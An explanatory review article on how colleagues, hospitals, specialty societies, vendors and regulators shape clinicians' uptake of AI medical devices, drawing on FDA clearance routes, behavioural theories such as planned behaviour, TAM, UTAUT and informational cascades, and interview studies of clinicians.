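# How colleagues, professional bodies, vendors and regulators influence clinicians' use of medical AI devices

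## What an AI medical device is and who decides to use it

An AI medical device is software that uses machine learning and that the law treats as a medical device because it helps to detect, diagnose, monitor or treat disease. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled scans, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these devices are standalone programs that run on an ordinary computer, and others are built into a scanner or bedside monitor. Companies use the software to speed up imaging, pick out CT scans that show serious conditions and spot possible heart arrhythmias, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Clinicians can seldom test a device's accuracy on their own, so they may look to what colleagues do, what the hospital and the specialty society recommend, what the vendor (the company that makes or sells the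 device) promises, and whether a regulator has allowed it onto the market.

Three products illustrate the range of AI medical devices. Hall's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a2z-Abdo-Triage for ten findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including acute appendicitis and stones in the ureter. Triage software flags scans with suspected urgent findings so that a radiologist can read them sooner. DeepHealth's Chest XRay detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and shows where they are on the image, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). With both products, a radiologist still interprets the image. LumineticsCore examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result without a specialist's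 reading. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

### Documentation tools and chatbots

Much of the AI that doctors use falls outside this definition. Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal category of "device" in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: software for the administration of a health facility, for general wellness, for electronic patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. A program that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note will usually fit one of these exclusions, unless it also analyses the patient's condition. Congress also excluded some decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals, if the professional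 can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot use that exclusion, which is one reason radiology products dominate the FDA's list.

General chatbots also fall outside the definition, because whether a product counts as a device depends largely on the purpose for which its maker offers it. A chatbot sold for writing and answering questions does not become a medical device just because a doctor types a clinical question into it. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, noted that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses a large language model or generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images.

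The boundary of what counts as a device may move. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should regulate generative AI devices. In November the Australian company Harrison.ai announced that the agency had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives the software priority in review but is not permission to sell it. A drafted radiology report looks like paperwork, but it contains an interpretation of the image, which is the part that concerns a device regulator.

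These distinctions matter when reading statistics about "AI in medicine". In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, and 39% reported using it for summaries of research and standards of care.

### Buying, opening and acting

A hospital's adoption of a device involves at least three decisions, often made by different people. An organisation buys the device. A clinician opens it, or at least looks at its output. Then a clinician acts on that output, by reading one scan before another, ordering a test or referring a patient. Uptake, meaning actual use in care, begins only after the purchase. A clinician's stated willingness to use a tool is an intention to use, which may or may not lead to uptake.

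The people who decide to buy a device may not be the ones who decide whether to act on its output. In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys triage software for abdominal CT. The purchasing committee signs a three-year licence, and the IT department connects the software to the scanners and to the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next scan. The software then processes every abdominal scan. At two in the morning it flags one for suspected appendicitis. The radiologist on duty opens the alert and glances at the preview, but she has had four false alarms that week, so she continues through the queue in order of arrival. She reaches the flagged scan fifty minutes later, the same time she would have reached it without the software.

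The patient gets the same care as if this hospital had never bought the software, even though the vendor counts the hospital as a customer and the software's logs record a processed scan and an opened alert.

The three decisions also differ in how easily they can be measured. Contracts and invoices record purchases, and computer logs can record opening. Acting is much harder to measure, because a researcher has to know what the clinician would have done without the device. Checking whether the clinician's decision agrees with the software's output is not enough, because a radiologist may agree with an alert she never saw. Another may look again at a marked spot and correctly dismiss it, in which case she has used the device despite disagreeing with it. Failure to act is not always a fault, and the radiologist in the example may be behaving sensibly if most alerts are false.

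Clinicians do not always choose whether to consult an AI device. When the software automatically flags cases on the worklist, the hospital has made that choice for everyone on the rota by installing it. Conversely, a doctor who wants to use a device generally cannot do so at work until the employer has paid for it.

### How a device reaches the market

In the United States, the FDA sorts medical devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices have been Class II. Devices reach the market by three main routes.

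Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to IntuitionLabs, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and its technology must either match or differ only in ways that raise no new kind of question about whether the device is safe and works. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device, usually without requiring a new clinical trial. The review can still be demanding. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reported the agency's statement that, for one category of computer-aided radiology software, every application it cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing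 or its results. The FDA publishes a summary for each cleared device, but *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in what such summaries disclose.

If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a classification for it. LumineticsCore came to market this way in 2018. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, so manufacturers of similar products can later use the 510(k) route.

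Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to high-risk devices. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence, often from trials, that its own device is safe and effective, and a comparison with an older product is not enough. PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smear slides, obtained premarket approval in 1995, and IntuitionLabs counts it as the first AI device the FDA authorised.

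Only a device that has come through premarket approval is "FDA approved" in the strict sense. The FDA keeps the terms separate in its own bulletins, which refer to "510(k) clearance, granted De Novo request, or premarket approval". "Authorised" covers all three routes. But Mesko and IntuitionLabs both use "FDA-approved" in the titles of articles about devices that are overwhelmingly cleared. Doctors know the word "approved" from drugs, where it normally implies clinical trials of the product itself, so a doctor who hears a cleared device called "approved" may assume it has evidence that nobody was required to collect.

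An authorisation also covers only a particular product for a particular purpose. AI software tends to change after release, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to submit the device to the FDA again. However, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing future modifications and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

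The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices as the FDA does. A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU requirements, and may then sell it in every member state. For the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer makes this declaration on its own responsibility. For other devices, including most diagnostic software under the current Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must first examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay. The phrase "approved in Europe" is therefore also imprecise. Salih and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets further obligations on transparency, accountability and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, including medical devices.

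### The number of authorised devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the log of the agency's device centre, records an update to the list on 4 September 2026, which brought it to 1,614 devices. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of them came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Only the last group, about 1.3% of the list, is strictly "FDA approved". Radiology accounts for 1,230 devices and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest field, for 154. Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

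The total is best taken as a minimum. The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching public authorisation documents for AI-related terms, and it has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive. It also adds devices late, and the most recent decision in the September update dates from 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Totals for past years rise as the agency fills gaps, so published counts for the same year often differ by a few devices. More important for the study of clinicians, the list records permission to sell a device. It doesn't show how many hospitals have bought the device or whether anyone acts on its output.

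### Who can influence the decision

Clinicians cannot always tell whether an AI device works by trying it. In 2026 the FDA rejected a petitioner's argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change made such software less safe or effective. In the decision, which Carey describes, the agency replied that in screening mammography a physician often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. For an individual patient, an error may become clear only after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. Other people's judgements are therefore valuable, and they can come from colleagues, employers, professional bodies, vendors and regulators.

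Colleagues can share experience of using the device on the same scanners and the same kind of patients, which no brochure contains. They can also show a newcomer how to use it, and doing what the rest of the department does offers a clinician some protection if a case goes wrong. But colleagues can also threaten a clinician's standing. A junior doctor may fear looking careless for overriding an alert, or dependent on the device for following one.

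As an employer, a hospital decides which devices appear on its clinicians' screens, and it can provide training, time and legal backing. It can also require clinicians to use a device, monitor whether they do and discipline those who refuse. Professional bodies, such as medical specialty societies, mostly lack that power over individuals. They write guidelines, run courses and in some fields accredit departments. Their endorsement, a public statement that clinicians should or may use a device, can make using it easier to defend, and a guideline that recommends the device can make not using it harder to defend in a negligence dispute.

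Vendors offer demonstrations, study results, training, trial periods and discounts. They cannot discipline a doctor, but they can raise prices or withdraw support for a product that a department depends on. Vendors include the suppliers of electronic record systems, who may control whether an alert appears behind a menu or in the middle of the screen. Clinicians have reason to discount a vendor's assurances because the vendor profits from the sale, but the vendor often knows more about the device than anyone else involved.

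Regulators have formal power mainly over manufacturers. The FDA can refuse to authorize a device, warn about it or press for its recall, but it generally does not tell doctors to use one. For clinicians, clearance is chiefly a signal, meaning an observable fact from which people infer a quality they cannot check themselves.

Harrison.ai, a vendor, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already held clearance for a related device and met conditions that included monitoring after sale. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, responded by urging the agency to ensure patient safety and device effectiveness. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, reasoning that one clearance does not establish a manufacturer's competence to develop the next device, and issued a final order in September. 康 (2026) wrote in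 a Taiwanese news report, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, that hospitals therefore need strict controls to ensure that their clinicians use the version the FDA cleared.

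## How theories of behaviour explain the influence of colleagues and authorities

A radiologist may start opening the alerts from a new triage program because her head of department wants her to. Another may start because three experienced colleagues already do, which she takes as a sign that the program works. The program's logs look the same in both cases, but the two radiologists would probably react differently to a report that it misses appendicitis. Psychologists have mostly studied the wish to meet others' expectations, while economists have mostly studied what people can learn from others' choices.

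### The theory of planned behaviour

The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory of planned behaviour from earlier work with Martin Fishbein, and researchers who survey clinicians about AI often borrow from it. The immediate cause of behaviour in the theory is intention. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, gave intention three determinants. Attitude is how favourably a person judges the behaviour. Subjective norm is the social pressure she perceives to do it or not to do it. Perceived behavioural control is how easy or difficult she expects it to be. Researchers usually combine them in a weighted sum:

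intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

Researchers estimate the weights from survey answers. Ajzen expected them to differ between behaviours and situations, so that in some cases only attitude might matter.

Intention leads to action only if the person has actual control over the behaviour, which a doctor lacks if her hospital has not bought the device. A survey question about intention also has to match the behaviour it is meant to predict. In Ajzen's example, a researcher who wants to predict donations to the Red Cross must ask about giving money to the Red Cross, not about giving money in general. By the same reasoning, asking doctors whether they intend to "use AI" is a poor way to predict whether they will act on one program's alerts.

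The subjective norm is a sum over a person's referents, the people and groups whose opinion might matter to her. Ajzen explains in *Behavioral Interventions Based on the Theory of Planned Behavior* that each referent contributes the strength of her belief that it approves of the behaviour, multiplied by her motivation to comply with that referent.

A hypothetical clinician, for example, is deciding whether to use a triage program. She scores each referent's view from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), and her motivation to comply with that view from 0 to 3.

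| Referent | Perceived view | Motivation to comply | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| Specialty society | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Hospital | +3 | 2 | +6 |
| Vendor | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+9** |

The vendor supports the device as strongly as the hospital does but adds nothing to the total, because the clinician has no wish to comply with it. The society's mild disapproval cancels half of her colleagues' support. If the society issued a guideline that she interpreted as support of +2, the total would double to 18.

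A vendor with a score of zero can still influence the clinician, but only through the other determinants. It can show her study results that improve her attitude, or give her training that makes the program seem easier to use.

Ajzen also restricts the sum to beliefs that come readily to mind, and researchers are supposed to identify these by asking open questions in a pilot study. If they skip the pilot and put "the FDA" on the questionnaire, they may collect opinions about a body that clinicians never think of at work.

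Multiplying the scores also causes a problem. In the abstract of his 1991 article, *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, Ajzen conceded that sums of this kind were "only partly successful" in relating beliefs to attitudes, norms and control, and he proposed rescaling the scores as a remedy. In the invented example, motivation to comply runs from 0 to 3, but it could just as well run from 1 to 4. On that second scale, the same clinician scores 8 − 4 + 9 + 3 = 16, and the vendor now contributes 3. Suppose another clinician rates her colleagues +3 × 3, the society +1 × 3, the hospital −2 × 0 and the vendor −1 × 0. She appears to feel more pressure than the first clinician on the original scale, where she scores 12, but less on the 1-to-4 scale, where she scores 13.

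It is hard to say what survey result would refute the theory. A small weight for the subjective norm would not, since the weights may vary. Ajzen had already observed in 1991 that personal considerations "tended to overshadow the influence of perceived social pressure", as quoted in the review *theory of planned behaviour*. A small weight can also arise because respondents' answers barely differ. If nearly every radiologist in a survey believes that colleagues approve of a program, that belief cannot explain why some intend to use it and others do not, and the regression will give it a low coefficient even if approval matters a great deal. Ajzen makes this point about women's perceived control over breast self-examination.

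Other results would count more strongly against the theory. If clinicians with no wish to comply with a vendor became keener to use a device after learning that the vendor wanted them to, with their attitude and perceived control unchanged, the theory would be wrong to multiply perceived expectations by motivation to comply. If past behaviour improved the prediction after researchers had accounted for the theory's own variables, the theory would be missing something. Ajzen himself proposed this last test and described the matter as unresolved.

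### Compliance, internalisation and identification

The technology acceptance model (TAM), which Fred Davis introduced in the 1980s, predicts whether employees will use a computer system. It originally relied on their beliefs about how useful the system is for the job and how easy it is to use, and did not account for the influence of other people. Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis added that influence in 2000 in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, which presented a version called TAM2.

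TAM2 includes three ways other people can change someone's intention to use a system: compliance, internalisation and identification. A junior doctor complies if she opens the program's alerts because her consultant checks whether she has. She internalises the consultant's view if she comes to believe, as he does, that the program catches things she would miss. Identification occurs if she uses the program because respected people in the department do and she wants to be seen as one of them. In TAM2, as Venkatesh and Bala (2008) describe it in *Technology Acceptance Model 3 and a Research Agenda on Interventions*, internalisation and identification change intention by making the system seem more useful, while compliance changes it directly, without changing what the person thinks of the system.

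Compliance depends on whether use is voluntary. People comply more readily with someone who can reward or punish them. A specialty society mostly cannot reward or punish clinicians as a hospital can, so it would have to persuade them that a device is useful or make using it a mark of good practice.

Venkatesh and Davis tested TAM2 on 156 users of four systems, two voluntary and two mandatory. They questioned the users before the system arrived, then one and three months afterwards. The model accounted for 34% to 52% of the variation in intentions to use the systems. Venkatesh and Bala then added influences on ease of use, such as computer anxiety, to make TAM3. Their data also came from 156 people at four organisations, with two voluntary and two mandatory systems, so the two papers may not be independent tests.

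In the TAM3 data, the standardised coefficient for the effect of subjective norm on perceived usefulness fell from 0.40 just after training to 0.32 a month after the system was in place and 0.13 after three months. Perceived usefulness predicted intention with a coefficient of about 0.56 throughout. Multiplying the two gives the effect that other people's views had on intention through usefulness, which fell from about 0.22 to 0.07. The effect of status changed less, at 0.27, 0.20 and 0.23. Subjective norm had almost no direct effect on intention when considered alone, but Venkatesh and Bala report a stronger one where use was mandatory.

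None of these people were clinicians; they were floor supervisors at a manufacturer, staff at a financial services firm, customer service representatives at an accounting firm and investment analysts. They also reported their own hours of use. Other people's opinions presumably lose influence because users find out for themselves whether a system helps. A supervisor scheduling machines can find out within weeks, but a radiologist often needs biopsy results to do so, and her colleagues' views might therefore matter for much longer than TAM3 suggests.

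Researchers could test TAM2 and TAM3 by following the same clinicians for about a year. If colleagues' views still directly affected experienced clinicians who were free to ignore the device, both models would be wrong about those clinicians.

### "Social influence" in UTAUT

Many surveys of clinicians and AI use the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which was published between TAM2 and TAM3. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight existing models, which had 32 variables between them, and merged them into one. UTAUT explains intention mainly by performance expectancy (the belief that a system will improve one's work), effort expectancy (how easy it seems) and social influence. Facilitating conditions, such as technical support, affect use directly. Social influence is the degree to which a person perceives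 that people important to her think she should use the system, which is nearly the same as the definition of subjective norm.

The researchers followed 215 employees at four organisations over six months. Each of the older models' social variables predicted intention to use a system only where use was mandatory, and only in the early stages. The effect had disappeared by the final measurement. In the combined model, social influence mattered most to older women who had recently started using a mandatory system.

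UTAUT accounted for 69% of the variation in intention, after adjustment for the number of variables, and for 70% in two further organisations. These figures depend heavily on the model's interaction terms, which let an effect vary with age, gender, experience and voluntariness. In the pooled data from the first four organisations, the unadjusted figure was 76% with these terms and 31% without them. Studies that measure only the main variables are therefore testing a much weaker model.

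The questionnaire also mixes different sources of influence. Venkatesh and colleagues measured social influence with four statements. Two concern whether people who influence the respondent, or who are important to her, think she should use the system. The others concern whether senior management has been helpful and whether the organisation has supported the system. A doctor with hostile colleagues and an enthusiastic hospital could get a middling score. The scale does not measure motivation to comply, and no statement mentions a professional body, a vendor or a regulator. In the invented example, the scale would not record the specialty society's objection separately, and the objection's effect on the score would depend on what the clinician thought "people who are important to me" meant.

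Physicians may not treat management and colleagues as one influence. In *How physicians embrace AI*, Cicin and Gürkan (2026) surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye using a model that combined the technology acceptance model (TAM) with the theory of planned behaviour. They dropped a statement about top management support from their measure of subjective norm because answers to it fitted poorly with the other answers. They argued that the statement measured the organisation's endorsement rather than social pressure, and that professional autonomy and peers matter more to physicians than institutional hierarchy. The poor fit supports only part of this argument, because it shows only that answers about management did not vary closely with the others. A physician could distinguish managers from peers and still do what the managers want.

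UTAUT is easier to refute than the theory of planned behaviour because it predicts who will be influenced and when. One of its predictions, that social influence has a stronger relationship with intention as people get older, already looks doubtful for clinicians. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) reports a pooled correlation of 0.66 between social influence and intention, but found that the relationship weakened with age.

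### What colleagues do and what they approve of

A descriptive norm is what people see others doing, and an injunctive norm is what they think others approve of. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, illustrate the difference with an online meeting. If everyone else has their camera on, the descriptive norm is to keep yours on. The injunctive norm depends on how the others would judge you for switching it off.

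What people in a hospital approve of can conflict with what they do. A head of department may praise a triage program that nobody opens, or radiologists may all look at a program's alerts while agreeing that no good radiologist should need to.

In TAM2 and UTAUT, subjective norm is injunctive, meaning that it concerns what others think one should do. One of the models that went into UTAUT included a statement about the proportion of coworkers who use the system. Venkatesh and colleagues dropped it when they cut each scale to the four statements that best represented it statistically, and they acknowledged that this method can narrow what a scale covers. Their published scale therefore contains no statement about what colleagues do. A survey that uses it could find little social influence even in a department where all the staff were copying one another.

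Kornowicz and colleagues compared norms learned from peers with norms learned from supervisors, in consulting rather than medicine. UK residents imagined being a newly hired analyst who could get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The scenario varied which option was usual in the firm, whether the newcomer had learned this by watching colleagues or a superior, and which option the newcomer chose. In every version the client disliked the resulting report, and participants then rated their regret.

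Participants reported more regret when the newcomer had gone against the norm, and also when the newcomer had chosen AI. The extra regret about AI was smaller if AI was the usual choice. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a superior made no significant difference. The experiment assigned the choice and measured imagined regret afterwards, so it cannot show whom people would have followed. But it does suggest that a doctor might hesitate to be the first in a department to rely on a device because she would feel worse about a bad outcome if nobody else there used it.

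An experiment would have to vary the two norms independently to separate their effects, for example by telling some clinicians that most colleagues use a device and others that most colleagues think clinicians should use it. If only the first message had an effect, models based on colleagues' approval would have omitted the norm that influences clinicians, which is what their colleagues do.

### Whether a regulator is a referent

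The FDA fits awkwardly into the sum of referents, because clearing a device permits its sale without recommending its use. If a clinician understands this, the FDA contributes zero to the sum, however much she respects it, because it has no view for her to comply with. But the theory concerns perceived views, so the FDA does, in effect, become a referent for a clinician who mistakenly believes that it recommends the devices it clears.

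Regulatory clearance can also affect a clinician's use of a device without any social pressure. It can make the device available to her, because a hospital may refuse to buy software that lacks clearance. It can also act as a signal that changes her opinion of the device. Cicin and Gürkan list regulatory approval alongside peer endorsement among the cues that shape physicians' trust in AI.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference a clinician ought to make. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a device would be useful in her department. She also thinks that a useful device would obtain clearance with probability 0.9, and a device that is not useful with probability 0.6. The second figure is high because a device can meet the legal standard and still not help her patients. These numbers are invented. The probability that the device is useful, given that it has clearance, is:

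(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

Out of 100 such devices, the FDA would clear 45 of the 50 useful ones and 30 of the 50 others, so 45 of the 75 cleared devices would be useful. Clearance therefore raises her estimate that the device is useful modestly, from 50% to 60%. A refusal would change her estimate more, lowering it to 20%, because only 5 of the 25 devices without clearance would be useful.

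The result depends on how strict she believes the review to be. A doctor who confuses clearance with drug approval might suppose that only one in ten unhelpful devices gets through. She would then conclude from the same fact that a cleared device has a 90% chance of being useful. If her hospital considers only cleared products, clearance cannot help her choose between them.

Researchers can test whether clinicians treat FDA clearance as evidence of a device's quality or as the decision of an authority. They could tell clinicians that most cleared AI devices reached the market without a new clinical trial. If clinicians treat clearance as evidence, those who had assumed otherwise should lower their opinion of a cleared device. Clearance should also matter less to them when they are given good accuracy data from their own hospital. If neither changes anything, they are probably deferring to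 the FDA or using clearance as protection against blame.

### Informational cascades

Colleagues' choices are also signals, but many of them together can contain surprisingly little information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, explained this through informational cascades, in which a person who has seen what others did is right to follow them whatever her own information suggests.

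Suppose the radiologists in a department decide one after another whether to use a program that is as likely to be useful as not. Each tries it privately first, and each trial has a 70% chance of correctly showing whether the program is useful. They can see each other's decisions but not each other's trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a radiologist goes by her own trial.

The first radiologist has a good trial and adopts the program, and so does the second. Anyone watching can work out that both trials went well, which puts the probability that the program is useful at 84%. Then the third radiologist has a bad trial. Two good results and one bad one still leave the probability at 70%, so she adopts it anyway. She would have done the same after a good trial, so the fourth radiologist learns nothing from her decision. The fourth is in the same position as the third was, and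 so is everyone after her.

When twenty radiologists are using the program, a newcomer has evidence from only two trials. Twenty favourable trials would have left almost no doubt that the program was useful. If it is useless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two trials both make it look useful and the whole department adopts it.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose the hospital publishes an unfavourable evaluation that is no more reliable than a single trial. The probability falls from 84% to 70%. For the next radiologist whose own trial goes badly, it falls to 50%, so she goes by her own trial and declines, even though twenty colleagues have adopted the program.

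Learning from colleagues can still be sensible. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the later theory, that learning from others can combine scattered information efficiently, whereas cascades can stop learning altogether. Much depends on whether people share their reasons. Radiologists who compare false alarms pass on what they learned from trying the program, so even the twentieth opinion is worth having. But if the hospital has switched the program on for everyone, a clinician cannot tell from colleagues' use of it what they think of it.

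If the cascade model is right, early adopters in a department should have much more influence than later ones. Evidence that the fifteenth adopter persuaded as many colleagues as the second would count against it. Mildly bad public news should also cause a sharp drop in use. If clinicians were instead conforming for fear of standing out, the pressure to conform would grow with the number of users, and a lukewarm evaluation would do little to relieve it.

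Adoption dates alone will rarely show whether clinicians started using a device because their colleagues did, because a sales representative who visits a whole department in one week can produce the same cluster of new users. This difficulty is familiar from the classic study of how American doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline in the 1950s.

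## Interviews with clinicians who use or are offered AI

Researchers can ask clinicians why they started using a device, which the start date alone does not show. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, all of whom had used an AI program for chest X-rays with their own patients. Most other interview studies have relied partly or wholly on clinicians who had barely used such a device or were only imagining one.

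### Chest X-ray triage in a Singapore clinic

The clinic takes about 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month, and radiologists normally report them in about an hour. Since January 2025 a program called Lunit INSIGHT CXR has analysed every image first. It marks suspicious areas on a heat map and lists possible abnormalities in the viewer the doctors already use.

If the program classes an X-ray as normal, the doctor can look at the image herself and send the patient home, and a radiologist reports it by the following day. If the program classes it as abnormal, a radiologist reports it the same day. The doctor can also ask for a same-day report on a "normal" X-ray, or act on an "abnormal" one without waiting for the report. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, and the clinic can recall a patient who was sent home if the report contradicts that decision.

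The clinic set the program to miss as few abnormal X-rays as possible, which meant more false alarms. In an earlier validation at this setting, the program caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and correctly classed 71.7% of normal ones as normal. Over about ten weeks in 2025, it classed 410 of 587 X-rays as abnormal, so the default for about seven in ten patients was still to wait for a radiologist. Doctors complained that the program flagged too much.

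Kuang and colleagues held ten individual interviews and two focus groups of five between March and November 2025. Thirty-one doctors at the clinic had used the program at least once. The researchers picked 20 of them to cover a range of ages and levels of seniority, and all 20 agreed to take part.

One doctor in a focus group said that human beings show a "herd effect". If many colleagues were not using the program, she said, "I might probably be influenced not to use it". Her colleagues' behaviour would then act as a descriptive norm against use. Another doctor, interviewed alone, said that if the rest of the team found the program useful, "it lends more credibility and I want to use it more". He was instead treating his colleagues' opinion as evidence about the program, a process called internalisation in TAM2.

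A third doctor had heard about a patient whose X-ray showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse. The program detected it and the patient received care. Such stories carry more information than a count of users, but they are skewed towards dramatic successes, because people are unlikely to talk about the program correctly passing a normal X-ray.

All the published quotations about peers and professional norms come from five of the 20 doctors, and Kuang and colleagues do not say how many others agreed. Based on their reading of the transcripts, they rank the institution's direction and safeguards as the most prominent of the organisational and professional influences, followed by the continued involvement of radiologists and then the doctors' colleagues.

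### Radiologists and the institution

Radiologists' endorsement was the one that mattered to these doctors. One doctor said that radiologists "had taught us in the first place" how to interpret X-rays, so if they found the program trustworthy, that added to its credibility. Radiologists have authority because they know more about the task, although they do not manage these doctors or work alongside them in the consulting rooms.

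Radiologists also protected the doctors by reading every X-ray afterwards. One doctor called this a safety net for everybody. Another said that without it the whole responsibility would fall on the family doctor, which she thought "quite unfair". The two kinds of influence are hard to separate. A doctor who sends a patient home because a radiologist will check the image the next day may have little faith in the program.

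The institution's mandate secured compliance, as TAM3 predicts, but many of the Singapore doctors also took it as a sign that the program was legitimate. One said the program seemed more credible when "the whole institution has put weight behind it", because he trusted the institution to have added safeguards. Another believed a government institution would give safety a high priority.

Many doctors also assumed that the program had been rigorously validated and that a regulator had reviewed it. They were right, since Singapore's Health Sciences Authority had approved it and it had gone through local validation and an institutional review. Some expected more oversight than this. One doctor expected testing by an independent outside body and continual audits.

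A doctor in a focus group said that in their culture people do what their superiors tell them and nobody asks why. He wanted the institution to explain the purpose of the program and to consult doctors before introducing it. Kuang and colleagues suggest that greater acceptance of hierarchy in Singapore might help explain the trust in institutions, but they did not design the study to test this.

The mandate was also mild. The clinic had the program analyse every X-ray, but doctors who distrusted a result could wait for the radiologist as before, so they had little reason to resent the program. Doctors might find a mandate much less reassuring if their hospital required them to act on an AI result.

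### Wide use as legal protection

One of the Singapore doctors gave a legal reason for following colleagues, which applies whether or not they are right. If a tool is "recognized as of high standard and it is widely used", he said, it can help protect a doctor legally, but a tool still on trial would be no help in a defence. His reasoning is plausible, because courts in many countries judge a doctor partly by what other competent doctors do. But he was giving his own view of the law, and the interview doesn't show how a court in Singapore would treat the program.

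If many doctors think this way, a good device could spread slowly even though nobody doubts its accuracy, because each doctor would be waiting for protection that only other doctors' use can create. The clinic partly avoided this problem by keeping the radiologists' reports, which Kuang and colleagues think is why legal worries were weaker than in earlier research. Still, a doctor who was less confident at reading X-rays preferred to wait for the radiologist, because she feared the legal consequences of relying on her own reading and the program's output.

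Some doctors refused to let their peers decide for them. One said that wide use does not make a tool correct, and that "I'm the one that has to call the patient back" when a plan turns out to be wrong. She was also the doctor who thought it unfair to remove the radiologists, so specialists still influenced her even though her peers did not. A survey that covered only "colleagues" could easily record her as not influenced by anyone.

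### Five other groups of clinicians

*A Multi-site Study of Clinician Perspectives* (Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) followed heart specialists and nurses in the United States from the design of a risk calculator to its use with patients. The calculator, the HeartMate 3 Risk Score, estimates a patient's chance of surviving one and two years with and without a left ventricular assist device, a pump that surgeons implant to support a failing heart. It is less opaque than software that reads images, and one physician said it was not a "black box". But its users also had to decide whether to trust a prediction they could not check on the spot.

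*Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eye-care professionals about software that analyses images of the eye. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with professionals in cancer care, where AI reads mammograms and outlines organs before radiotherapy.

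The remaining two studies were more hypothetical. For *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, Negash, Gundlack and colleagues (2025) showed German doctors a video with three examples: an app that checks symptoms, an AI-generated medication plan, and voice documentation. For *Clinical perspectives on AI integration*, Masawi, Miller and colleagues (2025) interviewed doctors in Wales about AI in diagnosis.

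| Setting | Participants | Interviews | Experience of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one clinic in Singapore | 20 primary care doctors | 2025 | All had used it at least once |
| Heart pump calculator, six US centres | 20 cardiologists, 14 nurse coordinators | 2020–2024, 76 in total | Interviews before and after its introduction |
| Eye care in Germany, Austria and Switzerland | 14 ophthalmologists, 8 other staff | 2024 | 4 used AI for clinical work, 4 were unsure whether their equipment contained any |
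| Cancer care, mostly in Sweden | 18 health professionals, 1 AI developer | Published 2026 | Mostly using or evaluating AI, with a few non-users |
| Focus groups in Germany | 15 general practitioners, 24 hospital doctors | 2022–2023 | Discussed video examples |
| Various specialties in Wales | 10 doctors | 2023 | Mostly little or none |

### What they said about colleagues

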